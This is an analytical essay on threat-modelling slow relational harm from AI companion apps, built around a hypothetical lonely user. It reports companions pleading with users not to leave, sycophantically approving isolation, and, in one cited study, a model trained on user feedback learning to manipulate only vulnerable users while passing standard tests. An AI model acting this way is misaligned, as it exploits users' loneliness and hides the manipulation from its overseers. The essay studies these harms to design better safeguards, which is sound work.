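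| A missing endpoint reduces autonomy | He thinks about cancelling, feels responsible for the character and stays | Ask people who nearly cancelled why they stayed |
| A missing endpoint weakens human relationships | The conversations continue after he has had time to make friends, and he stops returning his sister's calls | Give some new users a character that gradually needs them less, and compare how often they see other people |

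The table shows what this approach adds to a misuse case. The misuse case records that he stayed when the character said it would miss him. The map adds a possible reason, that he feels responsible for the character, and a way to test it. If most people who nearly cancel say they stayed because they enjoy the conversations, the team should doubt that guilt kept them there and consider other explanations.

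The comparison with a better design also produces ideas that a list of threats would not. Knox and colleagues suggest a character that matures and becomes less dependent on its user, or one whose story reaches a conclusion. They mention Tamagotchis, the electronic pets of the 1990s, which died if children neglected them, causing distress. Some Tamagotchis instead grew up, found a partner and left. In the man's case, the company could present the character from the start as a companion for his first months in a new city, and design it for shorter conversations as he settles in.

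Ending a relationship with a companion could also do harm. Knox and colleagues list "vulnerability to product sunsetting", the chance that a company will withdraw a companion, as another harmful trait, and report that some users mourned when OpenAI removed the GPT-4o model from its main interface. A company that ended the man's relationship for his own good might cause the same grief. Knox and colleagues also acknowledge that human relationships end in death and separation, and that it is unclear whether such endings do less harm than a companion that never leaves. Their definition of harm requires only one better alternative, so a companion with a gentle ending would be enough to show that the endless version is harmful, but someone would still have to build it and check that it is better.

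The missing endpoint explains only part of what happened over the six months. It has little to do with the character's approval when he skipped an evening with colleagues. That approval is closer to sycophancy, another trait on the list. A team would need several maps and some way to combine them.

A more basic limitation of the maps is that their arrows run in only one direction. Knox and colleagues say they chose to give little attention to links that run backwards or connect two causes or two harms. But the man's isolation is both a result of his use and a reason for more of it. He sees fewer people, so his evenings are emptier and he talks to the character for longer. This loop may matter more than any single arrow for understanding a slow decline.

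### What Replika users chose to post

Zhang and colleagues studied users' accounts of what had happened, whereas Knox and colleagues reason about what might happen. Zhang and colleagues downloaded six years of posts, up to March 2023, from Reddit's largest forum for Replika users. Many posts included screenshots of conversations. Software turned the images into text and identified the speaker by which side of the screen each message was on. This produced 35,390 excerpts, typically a few exchanges long, from 10,149 users, along with what the users had written about them.

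Two researchers coded 2,000 excerpts by hand, and GPT-4o coded the rest using definitions and examples. The model's agreement with the researchers on the hand-coded excerpts was acceptable but far from perfect, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.66, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Altogether, about 29% of excerpts were coded as containing harmful behaviour, which was sorted into six categories.

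| Category | Share of harmful cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 34.3% | Replika continues a sexual advance after the user refuses |
| Relational transgression | 25.9% | It tells a user to leave work early and spend more time with it |
| False or misleading information | 18.7% | It claims that it no longer feels like an AI |
| Verbal abuse and hate | 9.4% | It calls the user a failure |
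| Substance abuse and self-harm | 7.4% | It responds to a plan to die by telling the user to be mindful |
| Privacy violations | 4.1% | It seems to know personal routines that the user never mentioned |

Relational transgression means breaking the spoken or unspoken rules of a relationship. About half of these cases involved disregard, such as changing the subject when a user was upset. The rest involved control, manipulation or infidelity.

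Zhang and colleagues also classify the AI's role by who starts the harmful behaviour and how directly the AI takes part. A perpetrator starts the behaviour and carries it out, for example by insulting the user. An instigator introduces something harmful, such as drug use, and encourages the user to do it. A facilitator helps with harmful behaviour the user started, and an enabler approves of it or fails to object.

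The last role is the most useful for the companion app. When the character approves of the man skipping an evening with colleagues, it is acting as an enabler. A filter for offensive language would pass the reply because it is friendly. A team that knows the role could write test conversations in which a user mentions withdrawing from people, and check whether the character asks about it. But the roles describe only what the AI does in conversation, so they do not cover the product team's decision to charge for older memories.

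The percentages are a poor guide to how often companions harm people, because users chose what to post, and people tend to share exchanges that are funny, shocking or upsetting. One popular challenge on the forum was to give Replika a virtual weapon and see what it did, which presumably added to the violence category. GPT-4o also probably applied the categories too freely. The researchers found harmful behaviour in 454 of the 2,000 excerpts they coded by hand, or about 23%, while the overall total implies a rate of about 30% for the excerpts that only the model coded.

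Slow harm is especially likely to be missing from posted screenshots. Each screenshot shows only a few exchanges, and the man would have had no reason to post any of his, since almost every reply he received was kind. Zhang and colleagues propose the term "relational harm" for damage to a user's other relationships and to the ability to form them, but they did not measure either. They infer the danger from behaviour such as Replika urging users to spend more time with it.

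The data are also old. When one user mentioned a daughter's bullying, Replika remarked that it was Monday and time to go back to work. A current model would probably respond with convincing sympathy, which is better for the user at the time but makes excessive dependence harder to spot.

### Following the person's state

Therapists have long had to consider whether a relationship meant to help someone is making them worse. For *A Risk Taxonomy for Evaluating AI-Powered Psychotherapy Agents*, Steenstra and Bickmore (2025) interviewed ten psychology professionals and one legal professional. The interviewees explained that therapy often makes people feel worse before they feel better, so distress alone is not evidence of harm. They also said that harm may emerge only later, when the client thinks back over a session. A company that makes AI companions also has to consider that a user who feels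 better every night may still be getting worse.

The taxonomy separates immediate risks, such as a stated plan for suicide, from potential risks that develop gradually. For the potential risks, an evaluator scores aspects of the client's state, such as hopelessness, worry and clinginess towards the therapist, from 1 to 10 and compares each score with the client's own baseline. Steenstra and Bickmore provisionally suggest that a change of more than one point might need attention, but they have not yet tested any thresholds or validated the taxonomy against expert judgment.

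Tracking change from a baseline works far better in the man's case than scoring replies one at a time. His clinginess would rise over the months even if every message looked harmless. But he was lonely and slept badly when he installed the app, so a baseline from the first evening would make later months look like an improvement. A second baseline at the end of the first month, when he was sleeping well, would show more of the decline.

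A companion company would also need to change what counts as a warning. Steenstra and Bickmore treat falling engagement, and the chance that a client will stop early, as risks in their own right. This makes sense in therapy, where people who leave too soon may miss treatment they need. In a companion app, it could give the product team a clinical-sounding reason to stop the man from cancelling. The list also lacks a scale for how often he sees other people, which would probably be the most informative one.

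A follow-up paper, *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues, 2026), applied similar ideas before any real patient was involved. The researchers paired six AI agents, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI, with 15 simulated patients who had alcohol problems. A language model played each patient and updated scores for internal states such as hopelessness during the conversation. In 369 sessions, the researchers found that some agents validated a patient's delusions and some failed to de-escalate suicide risk.

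A company could simulate the man's 180 evenings in much less than six months. Steenstra and colleagues argue that human testers cannot reveal this kind of harm, because someone playing a patient is not really affected by the conversation. The same objection applies to a language model playing a patient, because the simulated patient's hopelessness rises only when the simulation's rules and the model's judgment make it rise. A team can use simulations to find sequences of replies that deserve attention, but not to establish how those replies would affect a person.

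### Safety engineering without an attacker

Engineers who design aircraft and nuclear plants have methods for identifying how accidents could happen. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) describe two of the best-known methods and report what people in the AI industry thought of them.

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists everything a system must do and asks how each function could fail. The team then gives each failure three scores from 1 to 10. *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health* defines higher scores to mean that the failure is more severe, happens more often or is harder to detect in time. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number.

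Suppose the companion company scores possible failures of its notification service. A reminder sent to the wrong phone might score 6 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 3 for detection, which multiply to 36. A reminder that brings the man back when he ought to be asleep might score 6, 8 and 9, which multiply to 432. These numbers are invented, but they show that the detection score can push slow harm up the list. The team would first have to recognise the second reminder as a failure, though, and that is difficult because the service is meant to bring users back.

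System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) avoids this difficulty. It is based on the work of Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer who argued that accidents in complex systems often happen without any part failing. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support (2026)* describes the target of STPA as "unsafe interactions between correctly functioning components", which describes the six months well.

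*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) explains the steps. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, meaning any violation of something a stakeholder values. They identify hazards, the states of the system that could lead to a loss, and then draw the system's control loops. In each loop, a controller acts on something, receives feedback and acts again, based on its model of the situation. A controller can be a program, a person or an organisation. The analysts then ask when taking, omitting or mistiming an action would be unsafe, and what could cause the controller to make those mistakes.

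| Step | Companion app |
|---|---|
| Loss | He loses sleep and contact with his sister and colleagues |
| Hazard | His use keeps rising while he sees fewer people |
| Control loop | The product team sets the rules for reminders, the notification service sends them, and usage records show whether he came back |
| Unsafe action taken | The service sends a personal reminder at ten after weeks of rising late-night use |
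| Unsafe omission | The app never suggests that he stop for the night |
| Unsafe timing | The app suggests a break in the sixth month, when he is already attached |
| How it could happen | The records contain nothing about his sleep or his friends, so the team takes each return visit as a sign that he is doing well |
| Safety requirement | The service stops personal reminders when late-night use rises for several weeks, and the company regularly asks users how they are sleeping |

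The most useful entry is the one about missing information. The team receives plenty of feedback, but all of it concerns the app. When a reminder works, the usage records give the team a reason to send another, even if the man is worse off. A data-flow diagram already includes the arrow from these records to the product team. A security analyst would ask whether somebody could steal or alter the data, while an STPA analyst would ask whether the data include what the team needs to know.

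STPA also lets the team draw the loop that Knox and colleagues' maps leave out. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse (2026)* discusses a similar idea, "vulnerability-amplifying interaction loops", in which well-meant conversational habits gradually reinforce a user's existing problems. Comforting replies may relieve the man's loneliness each evening but also make it easier for him to stay home.

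A completed analysis can give false confidence, though. *Unsafe at any AUC (2026)* warns that an analysis is valid only within the frame its makers choose, and that they may substitute proxies for what matters. It also warns that a detailed analysis makes people more likely to mistake passing it for being safe. The companion team might use a weekly question about sleep as its proxy for the man's wellbeing. If he slept well but had stopped seeing anyone, the team would find no problem under its new safety requirement.

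### Published uses close to companion chatbots

No one appears to have published an FMEA or STPA of a companion chatbot, partly because outside researchers lack access to the systems. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI (2025)*, a study of reported incidents, borrows the idea of a failure mode but notes that researchers with only public data cannot examine a system's components or control actions. The companies could do the analysis but have little reason to publish it.

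Rismani, Dobbe and Moon tested STPA on three AI systems: a warning tool for infections in premature babies, an automated insulin controller, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They found that its main steps carried over with some adaptation, and they turned their experience into a guideline called PHASE. They report that PHASE helps analysts find hazards in which separate issues accumulate. This seems to mean problems that add up across a system and its development, rather than over months of conversation with one person.

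The closest published exercise is *EHAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2024), which analyzes a robot called Ari. It adapts a technique from the 1960s in which a team applies guide words such as "more", "late" and "opposite" to each function of a system. One of Ari's functions was to detect that its user might be lonely and offer a video call with a relative. The researchers asked what would happen if Ari did this more than the user expected. They identified "robot addiction", in which the user comes to prefer Ari to other people, and "erosion of confidence", in which the user starts to doubt their own feelings because Ari keeps suggesting that they are lonely.

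This is encouraging because Ari's function was meant to connect people with their families, and the team still identified how it could isolate them. The participants thought they would probably have missed both hazards without the guide words. But they were the paper's five authors, and addiction was already on the list of 20 ethical hazards in BS 8611, a British standard for robots that *RoboTed (2020)* also uses. A team making a companion app could start by spending an afternoon on that list, which also includes deception and anthropomorphisation.

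To catch slow harm, the guide words would need one change. Menon and colleagues apply them to differences between what a robot does and what its user expects. By the third month, the man expects a message at ten every evening, so there is no difference to find when the app sends one. A team could instead compare what happens each month with what he wanted when he signed up, which was probably some company while he settled in.

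### The security practitioner's reply

A security engineer might accept nearly all of this and still not know what to change. STRIDE ties each threat to a component and usually suggests a type of repair. "Commercial incentives" is not a component, and no engineer can fix it. Two teams could also draw quite different maps of the same trait, and they would have no rule for deciding when either map was complete. A team can use the Replika categories to write tests, but not to decide whether to change the memory store, the notifications or the model. The therapy scales describe the user's state but don't identify which part of the product affected it.

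One response is to measure something the company controls. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, define eight observable behaviours in an AI's replies that may raise the risk of psychological harm, and train software to detect them so that a company can add up the results over time. They do not try to detect the harm itself, because it depends on circumstances a company cannot see. An engineer can track such a count from one release to the next. But the training data are synthetic, and a count based only on replies would miss the reminders and the charge for older memories.

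The objection is weaker against STPA, which has definite steps and connects each hazard to a controller that someone can change. PHASE's developers say it creates a traceable chain from a harm to the people who can reduce it. The remaining problem is the effort required. For the insulin controller alone, the lead researcher met monthly for eight months with two machine-learning researchers, one of whom had developed insulin-injection algorithms.

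Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners from six companies, who agreed strongly that FMEA and STPA would give their work useful structure. But FMEA offered them no systematic way to think about how people and the system affect each other, and with STPA they struggled to decide where a system ends. Some doubted that either method would work for a large language model with many possible uses. A companion app is easier in this respect because it has one main purpose and a known set of parts. One product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies would need to hire a new kind of person.

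Authority may be a bigger obstacle than skill. One ethics analyst said the people who assess a component may have no power to act on what they find. A research scientist in the same study expected product teams to say that this kind of work is nice but doesn't match how the company measures their performance. At the companion company, a security engineer could cut the notification service off from the memory store, but probably could not stop managers from judging the product team by return visits.

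## Does a relational threat need an adversary?

Security engineers usually begin a threat model by asking who might attack, what that person wants and what they can already reach. The answers guide the choice of defenses, such as better locks against a burglar or better records against a dishonest clerk. If the companion team asks who attacked the man during his six months, it may decide that nobody did and move on.

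There are four plausible explanations for why he stayed in the app, though. The company earns money when he stays. The language model may have learned to plead during training, without anyone asking for it. He was lonely and worried before he installed anything. Another person may have used software to influence him. Several of these can operate together, but they need different solutions, so a team that misidentifies the cause will probably fix the wrong thing.

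### The company's interest in keeping him

In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) describe an "engagement-wellbeing paradox", in which a developer can profit from prolonging the loneliness it promises to relieve. They accept that the developer's and user's interests align up to a point, because people pay for a service they value, but argue that these interests diverge when deeper attachment improves retention and leaves the user worse off. As evidence, they cite apps that are free at first and later charge for romance or a richer personality, and Replika adverts that they say target lonely men and people with childhood trauma.

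The strength of this conflict depends on how the company makes money. Muldoon and Parke cite an investment firm's estimate that companion apps earn about three US cents per hour of use through subscriptions, and that advertising could raise this fivefold. At those average rates, the man's two hours a night would bring in about $1.80 a month now and $9 with advertising. But his subscription costs the same whether he talks for half an hour or two hours, so the company currently gains when he renews and earns nothing extra from his lost sleep. If it sold advertising, it would earn more each time he stayed up late to talk. A team should therefore write down what the company earns money from before debating anyone's motives.

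The article is a theoretical argument and doesn't measure effects on users. Muldoon and Parke acknowledge that the pattern does not affect everyone. There is also some evidence against assuming that companions are unusually hard to stop using. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day randomised trial in which 183 people either talked to an AI companion or played word games every day. At a follow-up four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming. People who agree to use a companion for a study may differ from those who seek one out. Even so, a team should not treat a revenue motive as proof that users become dependent.

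### A threat model of companion apps

*Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem* (Brigham, Qin and Kohno, 2026) contains the closest published threat model to the one this team needs. The model divides threats into two classes. Application-level threats come from the app and affect its user, whether or not the company intends them, so they include both manipulative design and careless privacy settings. User-level threats come from malicious people who use the app's features to harm someone else. Only user-level threats have an adversary in the usual sense, and four of the model's five threat categories are application-level.

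In October 2025, Brigham and colleagues searched Apple's and Google's app stores for AI companions, girlfriends and boyfriends, and found 489 distinct apps. In December, one researcher tested 30 of them, from opening the app to deleting the account. Ten were the apps with the most reviews, ten were chosen at random from the rest of the top 10%, and ten came from the remaining 90%. In each app, the researcher sent nine scripted messages drawn from real chat logs, including a request for friendship, a question about whether the companion was human, and a statement that the user was depressed.

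| What the researcher found | Apps out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Payment for enhanced chat, such as unlimited messages | 19 |
| Levels for the companion or the user, many of which rise with use | 12 |
| A feed of companions to swipe through, as on a dating app | 8 |
| A request to track the user's activity in other apps and websites | 8 |
| Questions about sexual or romantic interests | 7 |
| In-app currency for watching adverts | 6 |
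| In-app currency for time spent in the app | 3 |
| A plea from the companion when the user leaves a chat | 2 |

Seven of the ten most-reviewed apps had levels, compared with five of the other twenty. This fits the idea that such features help an app grow, although successful companies can also afford to build more features.

The findings on anthropomorphism cover more than a companion's name, face and fluent conversation. In the two apps with a plea, the interface suggested that leaving would be "cruel" to the companion. Replika's account-deletion screen showed the companion with crossed arms and the words "Is this the end?", and EVA AI Girlfriend presented adverts for its premium tier as if they came from the companion. These examples help to establish responsibility because somebody at the company almost certainly wrote or approved a deletion screen, whereas a model might produce a clingy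 sentence that no one planned.

Brigham and colleagues found privacy policies for 27 of the apps. Nineteen said the company collects users' interactions with companions, and nine said explicitly that it would use users' content to train AI models. One app gave in-app currency to users who supplied details such as height, weight and occupation. Google's store listings for three apps said they did not encrypt data in transit, and listings for five said users could not request deletion. Brigham and colleagues treat this mainly as a privacy problem. They warn that intimate conversations might leak or reach people the user did not expect, but they don't list the risk that the company itself uses a worry the user confided to bring them back to the app.

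Brigham and colleagues call the anthropomorphic and engagement features "potential" dark patterns, meaning designs that may steer people against their own interests, because they observed the features but not their effects. The walk-throughs' nine messages were too few to create a relationship, and they covered a single month, just before a California law began requiring such platforms to screen for suicidal thoughts. The study excluded general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which some people use as companions. It also left to future work how weaknesses in the underlying model combine with emotional manipulation and persistent relationships. The man's team would need that work most, since the model produced the reply about a quiet night in.

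### Replies to a farewell

The evidence is better on what the models write when a user tries to leave. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, the study behind step 6 of the misuse case, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two co-authors simulated farewells on six popular apps and collected 200 replies from each. Coders judged 59% of the replies manipulative at PolyBuzz, 57% at Talkie, 31% at Replika, 26.5% at Character.ai and 13.5% at Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five. They found no manipulative replies from the sixth app, Flourish, a wellness product that operates as a public benefit corporation.

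Flourish was also the only one of the six apps without paid extras, but it differed from the others in other ways too, so this one case can't show whether its business model explains its rate. Revenue alone doesn't explain the variation among the other five, whose rates differed more than fourfold even though all had a financial interest in longer use. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertising, and between them they had the two highest rates of the five and the lowest.

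The paper's abstract mentions four preregistered experiments besides the audit, but the text describes three, each with about 1,150 adults. In the main one, people chatted for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie, sent a goodbye and received one of six replies. One reply was neutral, and the other five copied tactics from the audit. People could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment, in which people read a similar exchange with an invented company's app and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

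| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average extra time | Average extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 15.5% | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Describes holding the user back | 13.4% | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Presses the user to answer | 19.8% | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
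| Complains that the user is leaving already | 34.2% | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
| Says the companion needs the user | 21.1% | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

All five tactics prolonged the conversation, but only briefly. The paper's headline figure is up to 14 times as many messages, but the baseline was an average of about one message for every four people. Even the most effective reply added about 80 seconds. Coders read 250 of the conversations that continued and found that 75% of those users had repeated that they were leaving.

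Curiosity explained much of the response to the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages after every tactic. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed, and neither did guilt. The guilt result counts slightly against Knox and colleagues' suggestion that guilt keeps people with a companion, but few people would feel guilty about leaving a character they had met 15 minutes earlier. In another experiment, the hint worked as well after 5 minutes of conversation as after 15. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that such a tactic works without a deep relationship, but they leave open whether a much longer relationship would make other tactics more powerful.

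The last column gives reason to doubt that customers will discipline the company. The hint kept people longest without making them any readier to quit, so a company could use it with little risk of annoying them.

The man saw a different tactic, in which the character implied that it needed him by saying it would miss him. In the experiment, such replies gained the least time and made people much more inclined to quit. A company that had tuned its farewells to keep people talking would presumably have dropped this tactic. Yet the two least effective tactics made up over half of the manipulative replies in the audit, which suggests that nobody had tuned the replies to prolong conversations. A company might care more about renewals months later, which the experiments didn't measure. De Freitas and colleagues do not know whether the behaviour comes from optimisation, developers' instructions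 or side effects of fine-tuning.

### A tendency that nobody chose

Training can produce manipulation that nobody requested. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with a small model that already had safety training. They let it talk to simulated users, trained it on the users' positive and negative ratings, and repeated the process. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs. Some gave better ratings when the chatbot encouraged them, and the model learned to encourage those users.

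The model learned this even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable in this way. It identified them from cues in their background and behaved properly with everyone else, so a company that tested it on typical users would have seen little wrong. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often missed the change too. Using another model to filter bad conversations out of the training data helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

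The users were simulated, and the researchers had asked for background descriptions that implied gullibility or dependence. This probably made the vulnerable users easier to recognise than real people would be. The study therefore shows that such a tendency can arise, but not that any companion app has it.

Real users do sometimes approve of conversations that could harm them, though. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined conversations with Claude, Anthropic's general assistant, for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will distort someone's beliefs or lead them to judgments and actions that don't fit their own values. Among conversations on which users gave feedback, those with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that trained on such ratings without other checks could make its model worse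 without anyone intending harm.

Someone is still responsible when there is no adversary, because someone has to decide what to train the model on. In the companion example, the app company shares that responsibility with the model's outside supplier. Either firm could be the source of the line about missing him, and each could sincerely blame the other.

### The user's vulnerability

In the same study, Sharma and colleagues used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. About one in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Conversations had disempowerment potential more often when the user seemed more vulnerable, attached or reliant. When a conversation risked distorting the user's view of reality, the user had most often sought out the distorted belief and built on it. These findings are correlations within single conversations,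 and Claude is not a companion app, but they make it hard to describe the user as purely passive.

People who choose AI companions may well be lonelier than average. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika and were markedly lonelier than comparable students. Thirty of them said, unprompted, that Replika had stopped their suicidal thoughts. A company that turned lonely people away might therefore exclude some of the users it helps most.

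Calling a user's loneliness a "vulnerability" in a threat model would be misleading, because in software the word usually means a flaw that engineers should repair. If a team treats the man's loneliness as the flaw, its remedies will all be for him to carry out, like the timer in the settings menu. His circumstances fit better under assumptions, where the misuse case in an earlier section put them. The company can expect lonely people to install a companion, especially if it advertises to them, so it should design for them from the start.

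### A third person

Some relational threats do have an ordinary attacker, such as an abusive partner who already knows the password. *Agentic Relationship Harm* (Tan, Igarashi and Echizen, 2026) examines a newer version, in which someone asks an AI agent to help manipulate another person over time. The person harmed may never have used the product. The man might, for example, make a friend online who writes messages with an assistant's help, and he would not appear on the data-flow diagram of the company that makes the assistant.

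To test agents for this, Tan and colleagues wrote 110 requests. Half were written as if by someone who wanted to deceive, pressure or control another person, and half as if by someone who suspected that this was happening to them. A small model running on a local computer gave harmful help with 69% of the manipulators' requests but harmful replies to only 2% of the potential victims' requests. A general instruction to be safe lowered the 69% to 60%, and a filter designed for relationship manipulation lowered it to zero without reducing the protective advice to potential victims.

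The result of zero harmful replies is less impressive than it sounds, because the filter blocked replies that an AI judge had scored as harmful, and the same judge then counted the harmful replies that remained. A second AI judge also found none, which makes the result more credible. In the main test, the researchers told the filter which requests came from manipulators, which real users would not do. A version without this information still stopped every harmful reply, but it also blocked one reply to a potential victim. Human annotators agreed only moderately on which replies gave harmful help, because many looked like ordinary relationship advice. Tan and colleagues argue that the harm lies in the whole course of assistance and may not be visible in any one reply.

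The concept of an adversary is necessary here. An AI should refuse a question about secrecy if it comes from the manipulator, but answer it carefully if it comes from the person being manipulated. The concept is also necessary for the user-level threats that Brigham and colleagues describe. Fourteen of the 30 apps they studied let a user model a companion closely on a photograph, and five of these also let the user control how the companion's body looked. Someone could use these features to make intimate images of a real person without consent.

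Whoever wrote the character is a less obvious third person. Sixteen of the 30 apps let users create companions and share them publicly. De Freitas and colleagues also audited PolyBuzz, Talkie, Character.ai and Chai, which are among those sixteen. Some of the pleading they recorded may therefore come from a stranger's idea of a devoted girlfriend, and that stranger may only have wanted to write a good story.

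### Name the company, name nobody, or drop the idea

Security engineers imagine an adversary partly because an adversary reacts to defenses by finding another route, as in Alexander's comparison with chess. For a designer, this ability matters more than whether anyone means harm.

| Source | Does anyone intend harm? | What may happen after a fix | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's revenue | Usually not | The product team finds another way to raise return visits | The managers who set its targets |
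| A trained tendency | No | More training on the same feedback produces a subtler version | Whoever chooses the training data, at either firm |
| The user's vulnerability | No | He may work around a limit, such as a bedtime cut-off | Partly the user; the company can stop taking advantage of it |
| A third person | Often | They try another feature or another product | The company can make it harder |

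A team that names its own company as the adversary has to ask what the company would do to win more renewals, and what it would try next if someone removed the personal notifications. This makes revenue part of the analysis. Some evidence suggests that revealing a hidden incentive changes how people respond to it. In an experiment for *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 488 people took advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Those who saw its tactics and incentives explained shifted their beliefs towards that objective 78% less than the others. But the researchers had planted the objective, so they knew exactly what to reveal. The explanations also went to users, whereas a threat model's readers may have bonuses that depend on the incentive.

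Calling the company the adversary causes problems inside the company. Engineers normally build controls that the adversary cannot switch off, but here the adversary employs them and approves the design. A manager could truthfully reply that nobody wants to hurt customers, and lawyers may dislike a document that a court could read later, so the team would probably end up with much milder wording. The label can also lead the team to look for the cause in the wrong place. If the pleading came with the supplier's model, the team won't find its source by examining the company's motives.

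A "no adversary" row is easier to defend in a meeting, and it has precedents in Kohnfelder and Garg's original definition of a threat and in the application-level class of Brigham and colleagues' model. But a threat with no adversary may also have no owner. One person might write "user becomes over-reliant" and another might suggest a timer, while the target for return visits stays the same. To prevent this, the row should also record which of the company's metrics improves as the harm grows, and who has the authority to change the harm's cause. For the ten o'clock notification, the metric is return visits, and the person is whoever uses that metric to judge the product team.

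Hazard analysis doesn't require an attacker, so a team could drop the concept and ask only how the product might leave someone worse off. This would avoid the argument about blame, but the team would need a separate process for thieves, former partners and the manipulators in Tan and colleagues' study. It could also stop expecting a reaction to each fix. A team that regards the pleading as a simple fault may fix it once and not test for it again. Given the results Williams and colleagues reported with filtered training data, a team would do better to repeat the test after every round of training.

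For people inside the company, the "no adversary" row with those two additions seems the best default. It puts the revenue target in writing without requiring anyone to admit bad intentions. But it gives the team no power over that target, so someone whose pay doesn't depend on return visits should also read the row. Outside reviewers and regulators have less to lose, so they could reasonably name the company itself as the adversary.

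### Evidence that could change the choice

Part of the disagreement is about causes, which a company could investigate quickly by sending the same 200 farewells to the supplier's model alone, then to the model with the character's description added, and then to the finished app. If pleas to stay appear in the replies before the company adds anything, they probably come from the supplier's training. If they first appear with the description, whoever wrote it introduced them, perhaps without realising. Outside researchers can seldom run this test because they usually see only the finished app.

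The company's records of its own experiments would be better evidence of its intent. If it compared several farewells and kept the one that raised renewals, even after seeing that users felt pressured, it would be too generous to say that there was no adversary.

The other part of the disagreement is about which approach helps teams more, and only a study of teams can settle that. Researchers could give similar product teams the same design for a companion app and have some name the company as the adversary, some fill in a "no adversary" row, and some list hazards without mentioning adversaries. Nobody appears to have run such a comparison. Independent judges could count the revenue-related threats each group found, then check months later which proposed changes had reached the product, especially those that cost the company money. If naming the company uncovered more threats but managers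 rejected nearly all the resulting changes, the "no adversary" row would be the better choice. If that row led mostly to timers and warnings, naming the company would be worth the discomfort of calling one's employer an adversary.

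## Can a method built on single interactions represent harm that accumulates?

A team has to find a relational threat before it can assign responsibility for it, and most of its tools examine one thing at a time. A STRIDE team works through a diagram element by element, and a safety classifier usually scores one reply at a time. The companion app could pass all of these checks while the man grew more dependent on it.

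### A small amount every day

A simple equation illustrates how this could happen, though nobody has measured the numbers in it. Suppose a person's dependence on an app starts at zero and begins to do harm above 0.5. Each day, using the app adds a fixed amount, g, while sleeping, working and seeing friends remove a fixed share, r, of the dependence the person already had.

dependence tomorrow = (1 − r) × dependence today + g

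If g is 0.04 and r is 0.05, dependence is 0.04 after the first day and 0.078 after the second. It passes the threshold of 0.5 on day 20 and levels off towards g ÷ r, or 0.8, where the daily loss equals the daily addition. For someone who recovers twice as fast, with r at 0.10, dependence levels off towards 0.4 and never reaches the threshold.

| Day | Dependence if r = 0.05 | Dependence if r = 0.10 |
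|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 7 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| 30 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| 180 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

Dependence never rises by more than 0.04 in a day, so a reviewer who allowed up to 0.05 a day would approve all 180 days for both people. Looking for sudden changes wouldn't help either, because the biggest rise comes on the first day, and by day 20, when the harm begins, dependence is rising by only about 0.015 a day.

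To tell these two people apart, an analyst needs a state variable (a quantity that carries over from one day to the next), a recovery rate, and a time horizon. The horizon matters because a one-week test would put the two people at 0.24 and 0.21, and a team would probably conclude that they were doing equally well.

Thinking about recovery also suggests remedies that reviewing single messages would not. If the first person used the app only every other evening, dependence would never go above about 0.41, even if every reply stayed the same. Halving the daily addition would have almost the same effect.

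Real dependence may not follow this equation, which treats the daily addition as fixed. The man's isolation gives him more reason to use the app. Suppose each day adds 0.04 plus 5% of the dependence he already has. Someone who recovers at 0.10 a day would then follow the first column of the table instead of the second and pass the threshold on day 20. But people may also tire of a chatbot. The daily addition would then shrink, and dependence might peak and fall.

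### Adding a level to the diagram and the misuse case

Data-flow diagrams already have a symbol, the store, for something that persists. A team could draw a store inside the user's rectangle, label it "dependence", and add an arrow from each feature that might increase it. The product doesn't hold the user's level of dependence, so the company would have to estimate it from usage records and by asking users.

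Recovery needs an arrow out of the store, towards the things that reduce dependence. For the man, these are his colleagues, his sister and his sleep, all outside the app. Once the arrow is drawn, the team can also ask whether each feature weakens recovery. Besides adding to dependence, the ten o'clock reminder may weaken recovery, because it fills an hour when he could have phoned his sister.

| What the analyst needs | On a data-flow diagram | In a misuse case |
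|---|---|---|
| State variable | A store inside the user's rectangle, with an arrow from each feature that adds to it | A column for the estimated level after each step |
| Recovery rate | An arrow out of the store, towards the people and habits that reduce dependence | A note between steps on what could lower the level, and what in the app gets in the way |
| Time horizon | Separate copies for the first night, the first month and the sixth month | A date for the worst-case threat, and dates for checking the level before then |

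The misuse case needs fewer changes, since the six-month version already had dates. The team would have to go through the same diagram several times, which is tedious but probably worth an extra hour for a product that people use every night.

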